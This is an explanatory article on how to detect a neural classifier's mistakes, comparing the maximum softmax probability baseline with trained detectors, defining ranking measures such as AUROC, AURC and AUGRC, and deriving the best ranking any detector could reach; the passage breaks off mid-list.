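# Detecting a classifier's mistakes: can trained detectors beat the softmax baseline?

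## What is a mistake detector, and how is it scored?

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes, such as a photograph to "ape" or "bear", or a film review to "positive" or "negative". A mistake detector gives each prediction a number, called a confidence score, that should be higher when the prediction is right than when it is wrong. An operator can then accept the predictions with high scores and pass the rest to a person. The idea of letting a classifier abstain was about sixty years old when *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) applied it to deep neural networks.

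A neural classifier produces a usable confidence score as part of making a prediction. Its last layer computes one raw number per class, called a logit. The softmax function then raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their total, which gives positive numbers that sum to one. If a photograph yields a logit of 3 for "ape" and 1 for "bear", the exponentials are 20.1 and 2.7, and the softmax output is 0.88 for "ape" and 0.12 for "bear". The classifier predicts the class with the highest softmax value, and that value, here 0.88, is the maximum softmax probability (MSP). The MSP requires no computation beyond the prediction itself. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) proposed it as a baseline, and trained detectors have been compared against it since.

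The system accepts a prediction if its score reaches a threshold and otherwise refers it to a person. A higher threshold lets fewer mistakes through but gives the person more work. Geifman and El-Yaniv measured this tradeoff for a classifier that was right on 93.5% of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. They set thresholds on the MSP using half of the held-out images and checked them on the other half. With a target of at most 1% errors among accepted predictions, the system accepted 78.6% of the test images and got 0.92% of those wrong. With a target of 5%, it accepted 96.0% and got 4.86% of those wrong.

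### Errors, novel inputs and failures

Researchers have built and scored detectors for three different tasks, and a detector that does well at one may do badly at another. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the differences with an imaginary classifier trained to tell apes from bears.

Error detection concerns inputs like those in the training data. For example, a classifier might label a bear "ape" when a tree hides the bear's head. The training data includes that species of bear, but the image gives poor evidence of what the animal is. A good error detector scores this prediction lower than correct ones.

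Novel-input detection, also called out-of-distribution detection, means finding inputs unlike the training data, such as a photograph of a meerkat. The classifier has no label for meerkats, so any answer it gives is wrong. The usual test scores the detector only on whether it separates novel images from familiar ones, regardless of the classifier's answers. A detector can therefore get credit for giving the half-hidden bear a high score, because bears are familiar, even though the classifier got it wrong.

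Failure detection means flagging every wrong prediction, whatever the cause. Suppose the input is an ape of a species that never appeared in training. The detector should flag the prediction if the classifier predicts "bear" but not if it predicts "ape". People can disagree about whether that image counts as novel, as Jaeger and colleagues point out, but not about whether the prediction is wrong. The half-hidden bear and the meerkat also count as failures.

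### Ten predictions, six measures

All three jobs involve ranking cases, so the measures below apply to each once we define which cases the detector should flag. For error detection, those are the wrong predictions. The table lists ten predictions in order of MSP, three of them wrong, and shows the effect of lowering the threshold past one prediction at a time.

| MSP | Prediction | Coverage | Selective risk | Accepted and wrong, as a share of all ten |
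|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | right | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.97 | right | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.95 | right | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.93 | wrong | 0.4 | 0.250 | 0.1 |
| 0.90 | right | 0.5 | 0.200 | 0.1 |
| 0.85 | right | 0.6 | 0.167 | 0.1 |
| 0.80 | right | 0.7 | 0.143 | 0.1 |
| 0.70 | wrong | 0.8 | 0.250 | 0.2 |
| 0.60 | right | 0.9 | 0.222 | 0.2 |
| 0.50 | wrong | 1.0 | 0.300 | 0.3 |
| Average | | | 0.153 | 0.11 |

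The most common measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of right predictions accepted against the share of wrong predictions accepted as the threshold falls. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen right prediction scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Seven right and three wrong predictions make 21 pairs of one right and one wrong prediction. The error at 0.93 scores below three right predictions, the error at 0.70 below six and the error at 0.50 below all seven, so 16 pairs are in the correct order and AUROC is 16/21, or 0.762. Random scores would get 0.5 and a perfect ordering 1.

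The precision-recall area treats the wrong predictions as the things to find. Precision is the share of flagged predictions that are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong predictions that are flagged. Counting up from the bottom of the table, the three errors are at positions one, three and seven, with precisions of 1, 2/3 and 3/7, which average to an area of 0.70. Hendrycks and Gimpel reported this area beside AUROC because AUROC is a poor guide when one group is much larger than the other. But the precision-recall area depends heavily on the base rate, meaning how common errors are. A random detector scores roughly the classifier's error rate, which in their image tests was 1.7% for handwritten digits, 5% for CIFAR-10 and 21% for the hundred-class CIFAR-100. If the correct predictions are the target instead, the same ten scores give an area of 0.90, against a chance level of about 0.70.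 A precision-recall area therefore means little unless it is reported with its chance level and the group treated as positive.

Coverage and selective risk describe how the system performs at a given threshold, which neither area does. Coverage is the share of predictions the system accepts, and selective risk is the error rate among those it accepts. At a threshold of 0.80, the system above accepts seven of its ten predictions, one of them wrong, so its coverage is 0.7 and its selective risk is 1/7. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) defines selective risk more generally, for any loss function, because accuracy can mislead when classes are very unequal in size or when a model labels single pixels.

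Plotting selective risk against coverage gives the risk-coverage curve, and the area under it is AURC. On a finite test set, AURC is the selective risk averaged over all thresholds, which is 0.153 in the example. Lower is better, but part of the AURC is unavoidable for any detector, because at full coverage the system has to accept the errors too. *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* (Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv, 2018) therefore subtracts the AURC of a perfect ordering, which puts every right prediction above every wrong one. In the example, a perfect ordering has zero risk up to coverage 0.7, then risks of 1/8, 2/9 and 3/10, so its AURC is 0.065. The difference, 0.088, is the excess AURC, or e-AURC.

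For large test sets, the AURC of a perfect ordering depends only on the classifier's error rate r and is close to r + (1 − r) ln(1 − r). Geifman and colleagues plotted the MSP and perfect-ordering curves for a CIFAR-100 classifier that was wrong 29% of the time. When its predictions were ranked by MSP, the more confident half had a selective risk of about 6%. A perfect ordering would have kept the selective risk at zero until coverage passed 71%. In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) call the distance between the two curves at a given coverage the selective classification gap. The e-AURC is the area between the curves.

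*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) introduced AUGRC, the newest of the measures. It averages the last column of the table, which gives the share of all inputs that the system accepts and gets wrong. Here the average is 0.11. A patient whose scan the system has already accepted wants to know the selective risk, the chance that this accepted answer is wrong, while a hospital choosing a system wants to know how many of all its scans, including those referred to a doctor, the system will accept and get wrong.

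AUGRC also has an exact relation to AUROC. With a for the classifier's accuracy,

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) · a · (1 − a) + ½ (1 − a)².

The second term is the score a perfect ordering would still get, and the first is the amount that bad ranking adds. For the ten predictions, the formula gives 0.050 + 0.045 = 0.095, while the table gives 0.11. They differ because the formula joins the points of the curve with straight lines, starting from zero coverage, while the table averages ten steps. On a test set of thousands, the difference is negligible.

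### Ranking is not calibration

These measures depend only on how the scores rank the predictions, so dividing every MSP in the table by ten would leave all six figures unchanged. Calibration is a separate property. If the scores are calibrated, predictions with a score of 0.8 are right 80% of the time. The ten predictions have an average MSP of 0.82 but an accuracy of 0.70, so this classifier is overconfident, which the ranking measures don't detect.

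A score can have good calibration or good ranking without the other. A score that assigned 0.70 to all ten predictions would equal their accuracy but would be useless for choosing which to refer. A score that put every error at the bottom could still use numbers that don't correspond to any frequency. Jaeger and colleagues argue that only the ranking matters for accepting and referring predictions. An operator who wants to refer a fifth of cases, or to keep errors among accepted cases under 5%, can choose the threshold on a labelled validation set without interpreting the score as a probability. Calibration matters when a person has to read the number or a later calculation uses it as a probability.

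Recalibrating a classifier is therefore a weak way to improve its mistake detector. An adjustment that changes the confidence scores but keeps their order does not change any of the measures above. Temperature scaling, the most common adjustment, divides all the logits by one constant before the softmax. This can change the order of the MSPs only when there are more than two classes, because the MSP then also depends on how the remaining probability is spread. Even so, Rabanser and Papernot find that order-preserving methods of this kind rarely change the ranking much. Some papers replace AUROC with measures such as the Brier score and the negative log-likelihood, which depend on both ranking and calibration, so a gain on them may not reflect better mistake detection.

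### When the detector changes the classifier

Two scores are easy to compare on the same classifier because both are tested on the same errors. However, many proposed detectors change how the classifier trains by adding a term to its loss, switching off random units during training (dropout), or giving it an extra output for abstaining. Each method then produces a different classifier, so each is tested on a different set of errors.

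Suppose a new method leaves all ten scores unchanged but makes the prediction at 0.60 wrong too, so the classifier's accuracy falls from 70% to 60%.

| Measure | Three errors | Four errors | Verdict on the worse classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC (higher is better) | 0.762 | 0.875 | better |
| Precision-recall area, errors positive (higher is better) | 0.70 | 0.89 | better |
| e-AURC (lower is better) | 0.088 | 0.062 | better |
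| AURC (lower is better) | 0.153 | 0.174 | worse |
| AUGRC (lower is better) | 0.11 | 0.13 | worse |

The added error has a low score and is easy to catch, so it improves any measure that depends only on ranking. Jaeger and colleagues note that the precision-recall area with errors as positives typically peaks early in training, when the classifier still makes many mistakes. The added error also improves e-AURC, which subtracts the AURC of a perfect ordering and was meant to make classifiers of different accuracy comparable. What remains after the subtraction still varies with accuracy.

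This has affected published comparisons. ConfidNet, a detector from 2019, is a small network that learns to estimate the probability the classifier gave to the true class. The original paper reported a higher AUROC on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 than a rival that runs the classifier many times with dropout and takes the highest of the averaged softmax values. Jaeger and colleagues reproduced that advantage in their 2022 benchmark, FD-Shifts, but also found that the dropout classifier was more accurate. The dropout method had a lower, and therefore better, AURC on both sets. Multiplied by a thousand, its AURC was 5.23 against ConfidNet's 5.32 on CIFAR-10, a tiny difference, and 67.0 against 72.7 on CIFAR-100, where ConfidNet gave the less reliable system despite its higher AUROC.

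Jaeger and colleagues recommended AURC as the main measure because it penalizes a method both for the errors its classifier makes and for those its detector misses. Two years later, three of the four authors helped to write the AUGRC paper, which argues against AURC because of how it weights errors. AURC averages the error rate over the top one, top two, top three predictions and so on, so an error ranked first adds 1, then 1/2, then 1/3, and continues to count down the whole ranking. In the first table, the mistake at 0.93 alone accounts for 0.110 of the AURC of 0.153. If the three errors were ranked sixth, seventh and ninth instead, accuracy, AUROC and AUGRC would be unchanged, but AURC would drop to 0.134. In AUGRC, moving an error up one place always adds the same amount to the score.

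So a system can have a better AURC than another even though it is worse in both accuracy and ranking. Traub and colleagues found an example on CIFAR-10 when comparing two methods from the FD-Shifts comparison. Deep Gamblers, which trains the classifier with an extra output for abstaining, had higher accuracy and better ranking, but a dropout-based score had the better AURC. A handful of confident errors, out of 446 errors in all, were mostly responsible, and inspection showed that those images were ambiguous or wrongly labelled. Across six data sets and 13 scores, replacing AURC with AUGRC changed the top three methods on five of the data sets. This is a good reason to distrust small differences in AURC. But someone who intends to accept only the most confident tenth of predictions still has reason to worry about confident errors, provided that they are real errors and not faults in the labels.

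Like AURC, AUGRC combines the classifier's accuracy and the detector's ranking in a single figure. By the formula above, a classifier with 70% accuracy and a perfect detector has an AUGRC of 0.045, and so does a classifier with 91% accuracy and a detector that guesses at random. On AURC, the classifier with the random detector needs about 95% accuracy to match the first. A buyer can use either measure to see which system makes fewer undetected mistakes, but a researcher cannot use it to tell whether the detector has learned anything. Both measures also give every coverage equal weight, including thresholds no operator would choose, where the system would refer nearly everything. Traub and colleagues suggest averaging over only the relevant range in such cases.

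The cleanest way to test whether a trained detector beats the MSP is to keep the classifier fixed and change only the score. Accuracy is then the same for both scores, so AUGRC is a linear function of AUROC and the two metrics give the same ranking. If a method has to retrain the classifier, AUROC should be reported with the accuracy of both classifiers, and the baseline should be the MSP of a classifier trained in the ordinary way.

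## What did the 2016 baseline paper show, and what did its learned detector beat?

Neural classifiers often give high softmax probabilities to wrong answers. Hendrycks and Gimpel attribute this to the exponential in the softmax, which can turn a small increase in one logit into a large change in the probabilities. The output is therefore rarely close to uniform, even when the input contains no evidence for any class. When they fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, the maximum softmax probability (MSP) averaged 91%. The MSP can still rank predictions, because it tends to be lower for wrong predictions and novel inputs than for correct predictions, even when all the values are high.

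In their 2016 paper, Hendrycks and Gimpel measured how well this ranking works on images, text and speech. They also trained a detector and concluded that the baseline "can sometimes be surpassed", but they tested the detector only on novel inputs, not on the classifier's ordinary errors.

### The softmax score as an error filter

The error-detection tests used nine classifiers, from a linear model that averages the word vectors of a film review to a 40-layer network for photographs. For each, Hendrycks and Gimpel sorted the test predictions into right and wrong and compared the MSPs of the two groups. The table gives their results in percent. The error rate is also the chance level for the area under the precision-recall curve.

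| Data | Error rate | AUROC | Precision-recall area, errors positive | Mean MSP of wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1.7 | 97 | 48 | 86 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs, 10 classes) | 5.0 | 93 | 43 | 80 |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs, 100 classes) | 20.7 | 87 | 62 | 66 |
| IMDB (film reviews, positive or negative) | 11.9 | 82 | 36 | 74 |
| Newsgroup posts, 15 topics | 7.3 | 89 | 42 | 53 |
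| Reuters news, 6 topics | 2.5 | 89 | 35 | 77 |
| Reuters news, 40 topics | 7.6 | 91 | 45 | 62 |
| Wall Street Journal (parts of speech) | 3.7 | 96 | 51 | 71 |
| Tweets (parts of speech) | 12.6 | 89 | 53 | 69 |

The table leaves out speech recognition because a transcript can have one wrong sound or twenty, so transcripts can't be sorted cleanly into correct and incorrect.

Every AUROC in the table is far above chance. Hendrycks and Gimpel rated 80 to 90 as good and 90 to 100 as excellent, though they called this scale debatable and imprecise. The precision-recall areas are less impressive because errors are rare. On CIFAR-10, the classifier got 496 of the 10,000 test images wrong. An AUROC of 93 means that an error scores, on average, below 93% of the 9,504 correct predictions, so about 670 correct predictions score even lower than the error, which is more than the total number of errors.

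Someone who checks images from the lowest MSP upwards will therefore go through many right answers. The precision-recall area is the average share of errors among the images checked by the time each error turns up. It was 43%, compared with 5% for checking in random order. On the film reviews, where the ranking was weakest, each error had on average about 4,000 right predictions with a lower MSP, and there were about 3,000 errors in all.

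Taking the MSP at face value is a bad way to set the threshold. Wrong predictions on CIFAR-10 had a mean MSP of 80%, so at most 40% of them can have an MSP below 50%. A rule that refers only predictions below 50% would therefore miss at least 60% of the errors.

Hendrycks and Gimpel also tried another free score, the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the softmax output and a uniform distribution. For K classes with probabilities p₁ to p_K, it is

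ln K + Σ pₖ ln pₖ,

which is zero when all classes are equally probable and largest when one class has all the probability. Unlike the MSP, it depends on how the softmax spreads the remaining probability among the other classes. They found that its results correlated closely with those of the MSP. A copy of their code for the digit experiment, notebook.community's *MNIST Abnormality Module*, includes figures for one training run with 146 errors. The divergence had an AUROC of 97.5 for errors and the MSP 96.7, while their precision-recall areas were 39.2 and 39.3. With so few errors, neither difference means much.

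### The same score on novel inputs

Hendrycks and Gimpel tested novel-input detection by mixing each test set with data from elsewhere. The MSP usually did well, with an AUROC of 95 both for CIFAR-10 images against photographs of scenes and for film reviews against product reviews. It did worse when the new inputs resembled the training data, with an AUROC of 75 for newsgroup topics left out of training and 61 for blog posts given to a tagger trained on newspaper text.

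These figures can depend heavily on the classifier. In the first version of the paper, Hendrycks and Gimpel used a narrower network for the photographs and trained it for less time. Its MSP separated CIFAR-10 images from random noise with an AUROC of 84, and the mean MSP on the noise was 98%. With the final version's network, the AUROC was 97 and the mean MSP on the noise was 77%. The AUROC for detecting errors barely changed, staying at 93 on CIFAR-10 and rising from 86 to 87 on CIFAR-100.

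Hendrycks and Gimpel told later researchers to compare each new detector with the MSP of their own classifier, on several kinds of data, rather than with the exact numbers in the paper.

### How the abnormality module works

The trained detector, which they called the abnormality module, relies on the idea that a network that has learned to rebuild familiar inputs will do a poor job on unfamiliar ones. The code on notebook.community gives the digit version in full:

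1. The classifier has three hidden layers of 256 units. A second branch, the decoder, starts from the middle layer, compresses its activations to 128 numbers and tries to rebuild the image's 784 pixels from them. The classifier and the decoder train together on clean digits for 30 passes through the data. The loss gives a weight of 0.9 to classification and 0.1 to the squared reconstruction error.
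2. All these weights are then frozen, so later training cannot change the classifier's predictions.
3. A small network, the scorer, takes in the ten logits, the squared reconstruction error at every pixel and the activations of the middle layer. It reduces them to one number between 0 and 1.
4. The scorer trains on clean digits, with a target of 1, and on spoiled digits, with a target of 0. A third of each batch is clean, and half of those clean digits come from images that the classifier never trained on. Another third carries heavy random noise, and the last third consists of blurred digits and digits turned on their side. Zeros get noise instead of rotation, presumably because a zero on its side still looks like a zero.
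5. At test time, a high output means that the input resembles clean data.

The speech version has the same parts but a different classifier, which takes in 11 short slices of audio, called frames, and identifies the speech sound in the middle one. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained the scorer on clean frames and on frames with artificial hiss (white, pink or brown noise). They tested it on speech with background noise from places such as airports, cars and restaurants, and on Chinese speech.

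The module beat the MSP in all these tests. On speech, the average AUROC rose from 80 to 97. The gain was largest for car noise (70 to 98) and restaurant noise (68 to 95), and smaller for Chinese speech (79 to 90). On digits, the average rose from 93 to 100 after rounding. The novel images in the digit tests included characters from other alphabets, greyscale photographs and typeface letters. On the typeface letters, the AUROC rose from 87 to 100.

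Both scores came from the same network, so a better classifier cannot explain the difference. However, the module's scorer learned from spoiled examples, which the MSP doesn't need. One of the digit tests was close to those examples, since the scorer trained on digits buried in random noise and then had to recognize pure random noise. The speech tests are better evidence that the module generalizes, because their background noises differed from the artificial noises used in training.

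Later work found weaknesses in reconstruction error even as a signal of novelty. *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance* (2018) points out that a decoder can sometimes rebuild an input that lies far from all the familiar examples in the compressed representation, and proposes measuring that distance as well. In a lecture on anomaly detection, Dietterich (2021) lists irrelevant features as a problem for reconstruction methods. For instance, background noise may be hard to rebuild even when the word is clear. The abnormality module may suffer less from these problems because its scorer also takes in the logits and hidden activations, but Hendrycks and Gimpel did not report how much each input contributed. To detect novel inputs, *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2019) also trains on examples of what to reject, but takes them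 from a separate data set of outliers.

### Why the gains do not carry over to errors

The scorer's training targets record only whether an input was clean or spoiled. A clean digit has a target of 1 whether or not the classifier gets it right, so training raises the scores of ordinary errors, which an error detector should lower.

The tests could not reveal this problem because Hendrycks and Gimpel kept only the inputs that the classifier got right for the familiar side of each comparison. In the speech test, removing the classifier's errors left clean frames as 41% of the total instead of half. The module could have given every one of those errors the highest possible score and still reached an average AUROC of 97.

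The classifier got most of the distorted frames right. Its error rate was 30.43% on distorted frames and 29.69% on clean ones. Suppose an operator runs 10,000 frames of each kind through a perfect novelty detector, one that scores every distorted frame below every clean frame and makes no other distinction. It flags all 10,000 distorted frames, including the 6,957 that the classifier got right, and passes all 2,969 errors on clean audio. Its AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones is 50.4, barely better than random guessing. The real module's scores also vary among clean frames and among distorted frames, so they may contain some information about errors, but the paper has no figure for this.

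The MSP's weak result on these frames may even count in its favour. In another speech test in the paper, which used a recurrent network, background noise more than doubled the number of edits needed to correct the output, and the MSP detected the noisy recordings with an AUROC of 98 to 100. The same kinds of noise barely raised the error rate of the module's classifier, and there the MSP's AUROC was between 68 and 94. The two networks differ in other ways, so this is not a controlled comparison, but it is the pattern to expect if the MSP falls only when the classifier becomes less accurate.

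Hendrycks and Gimpel knew that the distortion had done little harm, and they presented the module's success on such inputs as an advantage. They argued that it may be important in practice to know that an input is unusual even if it does not greatly confuse the network. That is reasonable for an engineer who wants to learn that a microphone has moved or that a system is running in a new setting, but most of those alarms are unnecessary for someone who wants to send only doubtful answers to a person.

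In the digit experiment, by contrast, every answer to a letter or a photograph is wrong because the only possible answers are digits, so finding those images does find mistakes. How the module scores misclassified digits remains unknown, but the figures on notebook.community give some indirect evidence. The code compares characters from other alphabets first with all the test digits and then with only the correctly classified ones. The module's AUROC was 99.50 in the first comparison and 99.59 in the second. Since 1.46% of the digits were misclassified, those digits on their own must have had an AUROC of about 93 against the unfamiliar characters. The same calculation for the MSP, from AUROCs of 94.12 and 94.81, gives about 48.

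The MSP gave misclassified digits and unfamiliar characters similarly low scores, while the module usually scored the misclassified digits higher. An operator could set the module's threshold to reject most of the unfamiliar characters and still accept most of the misclassified digits. At a threshold of 0.5, the module flagged 107 of the 10,000 test digits. The classifier had got 146 wrong, so the module missed at least 39 errors. These figures come from a single run and don't show how well the module ranks errors below correct answers. The code reports error detection only for the MSP and the divergence. It had already stored the module's output and the classifier's answer for every test digit, so measuring the module's error detection would have taken only a few more lines.

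The evidence that the baseline "can sometimes be surpassed" is narrow. For one classifier of digits and one of speech sounds, a scorer trained on artificially distorted examples separated novel inputs from correctly classified familiar ones better than the same classifier's MSP did. The paper's conclusion claims little more than that, but its abstract makes the remark about both detection tasks together, so readers may take it more broadly. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits the 2016 paper with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection" and, five years later, still called the MSP "nontrivial to surpass" as a general baseline. On error detection, the 2016 paper showed that the MSP reaches an AUROC of 82 to 97, but left open whether any trained detector could do better. Answering that requires a detector trained on the classifier's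 own successes and errors, which other researchers later built.

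## How good could any detector be?

A detector can use the input and anything the classifier computes from it, but not the true label. When the input doesn't fully determine the label, a detector can't tell for certain whether the prediction is right. It can only estimate how likely the prediction is to be wrong.

Suppose 1,000 people each write a digit and all produce the same smudged image, though 700 meant a 4 and 300 meant a 9. A classifier that answers "4" is wrong in 30% of these cases, and any detector has to give all 1,000 the same score. Let e(x) be the probability that the classifier's answer to input x is wrong. No detector can do better on average than one that ranks inputs by their exact e(x), though another might beat it by luck on a small test set.

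### Why the error probability gives the best ranking

One argument assigns a penalty to referring an input to a person, and it leads to Chow's rule, published in 1970. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2021) states the rule in modern form. A wrong answer has a penalty of 1, a right answer has none, and a referral has a fixed penalty, usually below 0.5. The average penalty for accepting a prediction is then e(x), so the system should refer the input whenever e(x) is at least the penalty for referral. If that penalty is 0.1, the smudged character goes to a person, and an input with an error probability of 0.02 does not.

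Chow's rule also picks the class to predict, which is always the most probable one, but a mistake detector has to work with whatever the classifier predicts. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (Soen, 2025) gives the rule for a trained, fixed classifier. An input is referred when the expected loss of the classifier's prediction reaches the penalty for referral. If all mistakes are penalized equally, the expected loss is e(x).

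If some mistakes are worse than others, the best score is the expected loss rather than the error probability e(x). Suppose a missed tumour has a loss of 10 and a false alarm has a loss of 1. A "no tumour" answer with a 95% chance of being right has an expected loss of 0.5, while a "tumour" answer with an 80% chance has an expected loss of 0.2. The system should refer the "no tumour" answer first, although it is more likely to be right. The measures used here count all mistakes equally, so e(x) is the right score for them.

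An operator may prefer to limit the workload or the error rate instead of setting a price. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) covers all three versions of the problem and defines a "proper uncertainty score", one number per input that is enough to build the best rule. To see why e(x) works for a fixed workload, suppose the system accepts an input with an error probability of 0.20 and refers an equally common one with 0.05. Swapping them lowers the expected number of accepted errors and leaves coverage unchanged. Once no such swap remains, the system has accepted the inputs with the lowest e(x). This holds at every coverage, so ranking by e(x) also gives the lowest possible AURC and AUGRC for that classifier.

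AUROC needs a slightly different argument, because it compares right predictions with wrong ones. Granese, Romanelli and colleagues (2021), in *DOCTOR*, start from the ratio between how common an input is among wrong predictions and how common it is among right ones. With a for the classifier's accuracy, Bayes' theorem gives

p(x | wrong) / p(x | right) = [e(x) / (1 − e(x))] · [a / (1 − a)].

Among all rules that refer a given share of the correct predictions, the one that refers the inputs with the highest ratios catches the most errors. Ranking inputs by this ratio is the same as ranking them by e(x), because a / (1 − a) is the same for every input and e / (1 − e) rises with e. Therefore, no detector has a higher AUROC than one that ranks inputs by e(x).

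If the softmax output equalled the true class probabilities, the MSP would be the true probability that the prediction is right, 1 − e(x), and no detector could do better. Even a detector that used every hidden activation in the network could not improve on it. Small errors in the MSP would do little harm. For example, if the MSP were always within 0.02 of the true probability, it could put two inputs in the wrong order only when their true probabilities differed by 0.04 or less.

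### A ceiling well below a perfect score

Even the best detector may look mediocre. Suppose half of all inputs have a 0.99 chance of being classified correctly and the other half have a 0.80 chance, and the detector gives each input its exact probability. Among 1,000 inputs, we expect these counts:

| Group | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 500 easy inputs | 495 | 5 |
| 500 hard inputs | 400 | 100 |

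The 895 right and 105 wrong predictions make 93,975 pairs. In 49,500 of them, the right prediction is easy and the wrong one is hard, so the detector orders them correctly. In 2,000 pairs, the right prediction is hard and the wrong one is easy, so the detector orders them incorrectly. In the remaining 42,475 pairs, both predictions are from the same group, so they tie and each pair counts as half. The AUROC is (49,500 + 21,237.5) / 93,975 = 0.753. On the scale in the 2016 baseline paper, 0.80 to 0.90 is good, so the best possible detector for this classifier falls short of good.

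The same reasoning gives the ceiling for any classifier. Take two random inputs with error probabilities e and e′. The chance that only the riskier one is wrong exceeds the chance that only the safer one is wrong by |e − e′|. With r for the classifier's error rate and D for the average of |e − e′| over random pairs,

best possible AUROC = ½ + D / (4 r (1 − r)).

In the example, r is 0.105 and D is 0.095, which gives 0.753 again. If every input had the same error probability, D would be zero and no detector could beat chance. An AUROC near 1 is possible only if nearly all errors fall on inputs that the classifier almost always gets wrong, or on a group of inputs so small that it contains few of the correct predictions.

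The best performance any detector could reach also depends on what the input contains. A photograph of a half-hidden bear may leave the species in doubt, while a second photograph from another angle shows which species it is. The best possible detector given both photographs would therefore outperform the best possible detector given only the first.

### What a rival to the MSP can gain

Real softmax outputs are not the true class probabilities, so another detector can beat the MSP by estimating e(x) more accurately. It might use features that the MSP discards, train on more data, or use a stronger model than the classifier.

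Such a gain is possible even when the classifier is well calibrated. If the classifier in the example gave every input an MSP of 0.895, equal to its accuracy, it would be perfectly calibrated. The AUROC would be 0.5, and a rival detector that separates easy inputs from hard ones would raise it to 0.753.

The error probability e(x) is hard to learn because nobody observes it. A labelled photograph shows only whether one prediction was right, and Granese and colleagues note that one cannot draw fresh labels for the same input. Good classifiers also make few mistakes to learn from. One with a 5% error rate makes about 500 errors on 10,000 held-out images. Granese and colleagues conclude that e(x) generally cannot be learned from training samples, so they approximate it from the softmax output.

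Franc and colleagues are more optimistic. They give two algorithms that learn an uncertainty score from examples for any classifier, and prove that both approach a proper score as the data grow without limit. This doesn't contradict the practical warning, since we can't infer from a guarantee about unlimited data how well a detector can do with 500 errors.

An operator who needs only one threshold has an easier problem. If a referral is one-fifth as bad as an error, the system only has to determine whether the prediction has more than a 0.8 chance of being right. Charoenphakdee and colleagues point out that whether the chance is 0.88 or 0.96 doesn't affect the decision. A detector could be excellent at one threshold and still have a poor AUROC, which depends on how the detector ranks every pair of a correct and an incorrect prediction.

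### If a detector finds mistakes, why not correct them?

Suppose a detector for a two-class problem flags 1,000 inputs and the classifier is wrong on 600 of them. Switching the answer on all 1,000 corrects 600 errors and introduces 400 new ones, which gives a better classifier with 200 fewer errors.

The best possible classifier predicts the most probable class for every input. With two classes, that class always has a probability of at least one half, so the probability of error, e(x), is never above 0.5. Any group a detector flags will contain at least as many right predictions as wrong ones, apart from chance variation, so the precision-recall area with errors as positives cannot exceed about 0.5, however good the detector.

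The limit on AUROC is less severe. In the most favourable case, every error falls on inputs where two labels are equally likely, and the label of every other input is certain. With the 10.5% error rate from the example above, the best possible AUROC would then be 0.941.

With K classes, the most probable class has a probability of at least 1/K, so the best possible classifier has an error probability of at most 1 − 1/K. This bound is 0.67 for three classes, 0.90 for ten and 0.99 for a hundred. If a classifier predicts the same class for a group of inputs and is wrong on more than a fraction 1 − 1/K of them, another class must be more common in the group, and predicting that class instead would reduce the errors.

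A detector below the limit can be valuable even when the classifier has no better answer. Suppose a ten-class classifier is right on 40% of a flagged group, and each of the other nine classes is correct for about 7%. The predicted class is still the best guess, but most operators would want a person to look at these inputs.

Headroom in detection is the gap between a score's performance and the best any detector could reach. Part of this gap is room to improve the classifier itself. Suppose a two-class classifier has an error probability of 0.02 on 9,000 inputs and 0.90 on another 1,000. The best possible detector separates the two groups perfectly and has an AUROC of 0.911. Switching the classifier's answers on the 1,000 inputs reduces the expected errors from 1,080 to 280, but lowers the best possible AUROC to 0.632 because the remaining errors are harder to find. AUGRC, which also reflects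 accuracy, improves from 0.0144 to 0.0104.

This matters when a detector trains on extra labelled data, because the same labels could have been used to train the classifier. A fair test of whether the detector is worth having should measure how much the classifier and its MSP would have improved with those labels.

A detector can beat the MSP even when the classifier's accuracy can't be improved. The classifier that gives every input an MSP of 0.895 already predicts the most probable class for both easy and hard inputs, so changing any prediction would make it less accurate. But its probabilities are 0.095 too low for the easy inputs and 0.095 too high for the hard ones. A detector that learns to tell easy inputs from hard ones can be used to correct these probabilities, and the corrected MSP is then as good as the detector.

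*When does a predictor know its own loss?* (2025) proves a general version of this link. If a trained loss predictor has a lower squared error than the classifier's own estimate of its expected loss, the classifier violates multicalibration, which requires its probabilities to be correct on average within many subgroups, not only overall. An advantage of α in squared error implies a violation of at least α/2. In principle, improving the classifier's probabilities could therefore remove the detector's advantage, though retraining a large classifier may be much less practical than adding a small detector.

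### Splitting the gap to a perfect ordering

Researchers rarely have the true error probabilities, so they usually measure the distance to a perfect ordering instead. Rabanser and Papernot write the accuracy of a perfect ordering at coverage c as

1 if c ≤ a, and a / c if c > a,

where a is the accuracy over all inputs. Subtracting the real system's accuracy at the same coverage gives the selective classification gap.

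The formula assumes that labels contain no noise, so a good enough detector could predict every error. The example with easy and hard inputs violates this assumption. At a coverage of 0.895, a perfect ordering would accept only correct predictions. The best possible detector accepts all 500 easy inputs and 395 of the hard ones, and the classifier gets 84 of these 895 wrong. No detector can reduce this gap of 9.4 percentage points.

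Rabanser and Papernot bound the gap by a sum of five terms:

- **Label noise** is the average error that even the best-possible classifier would make on the accepted inputs.
- **Limited model** is meant to measure how much worse the actual classifier is than the best-possible one on those inputs.
- **Ranking error** is the accuracy lost because the score accepts the wrong inputs. It compares the accepted inputs with an equally large set chosen by the true error probability.
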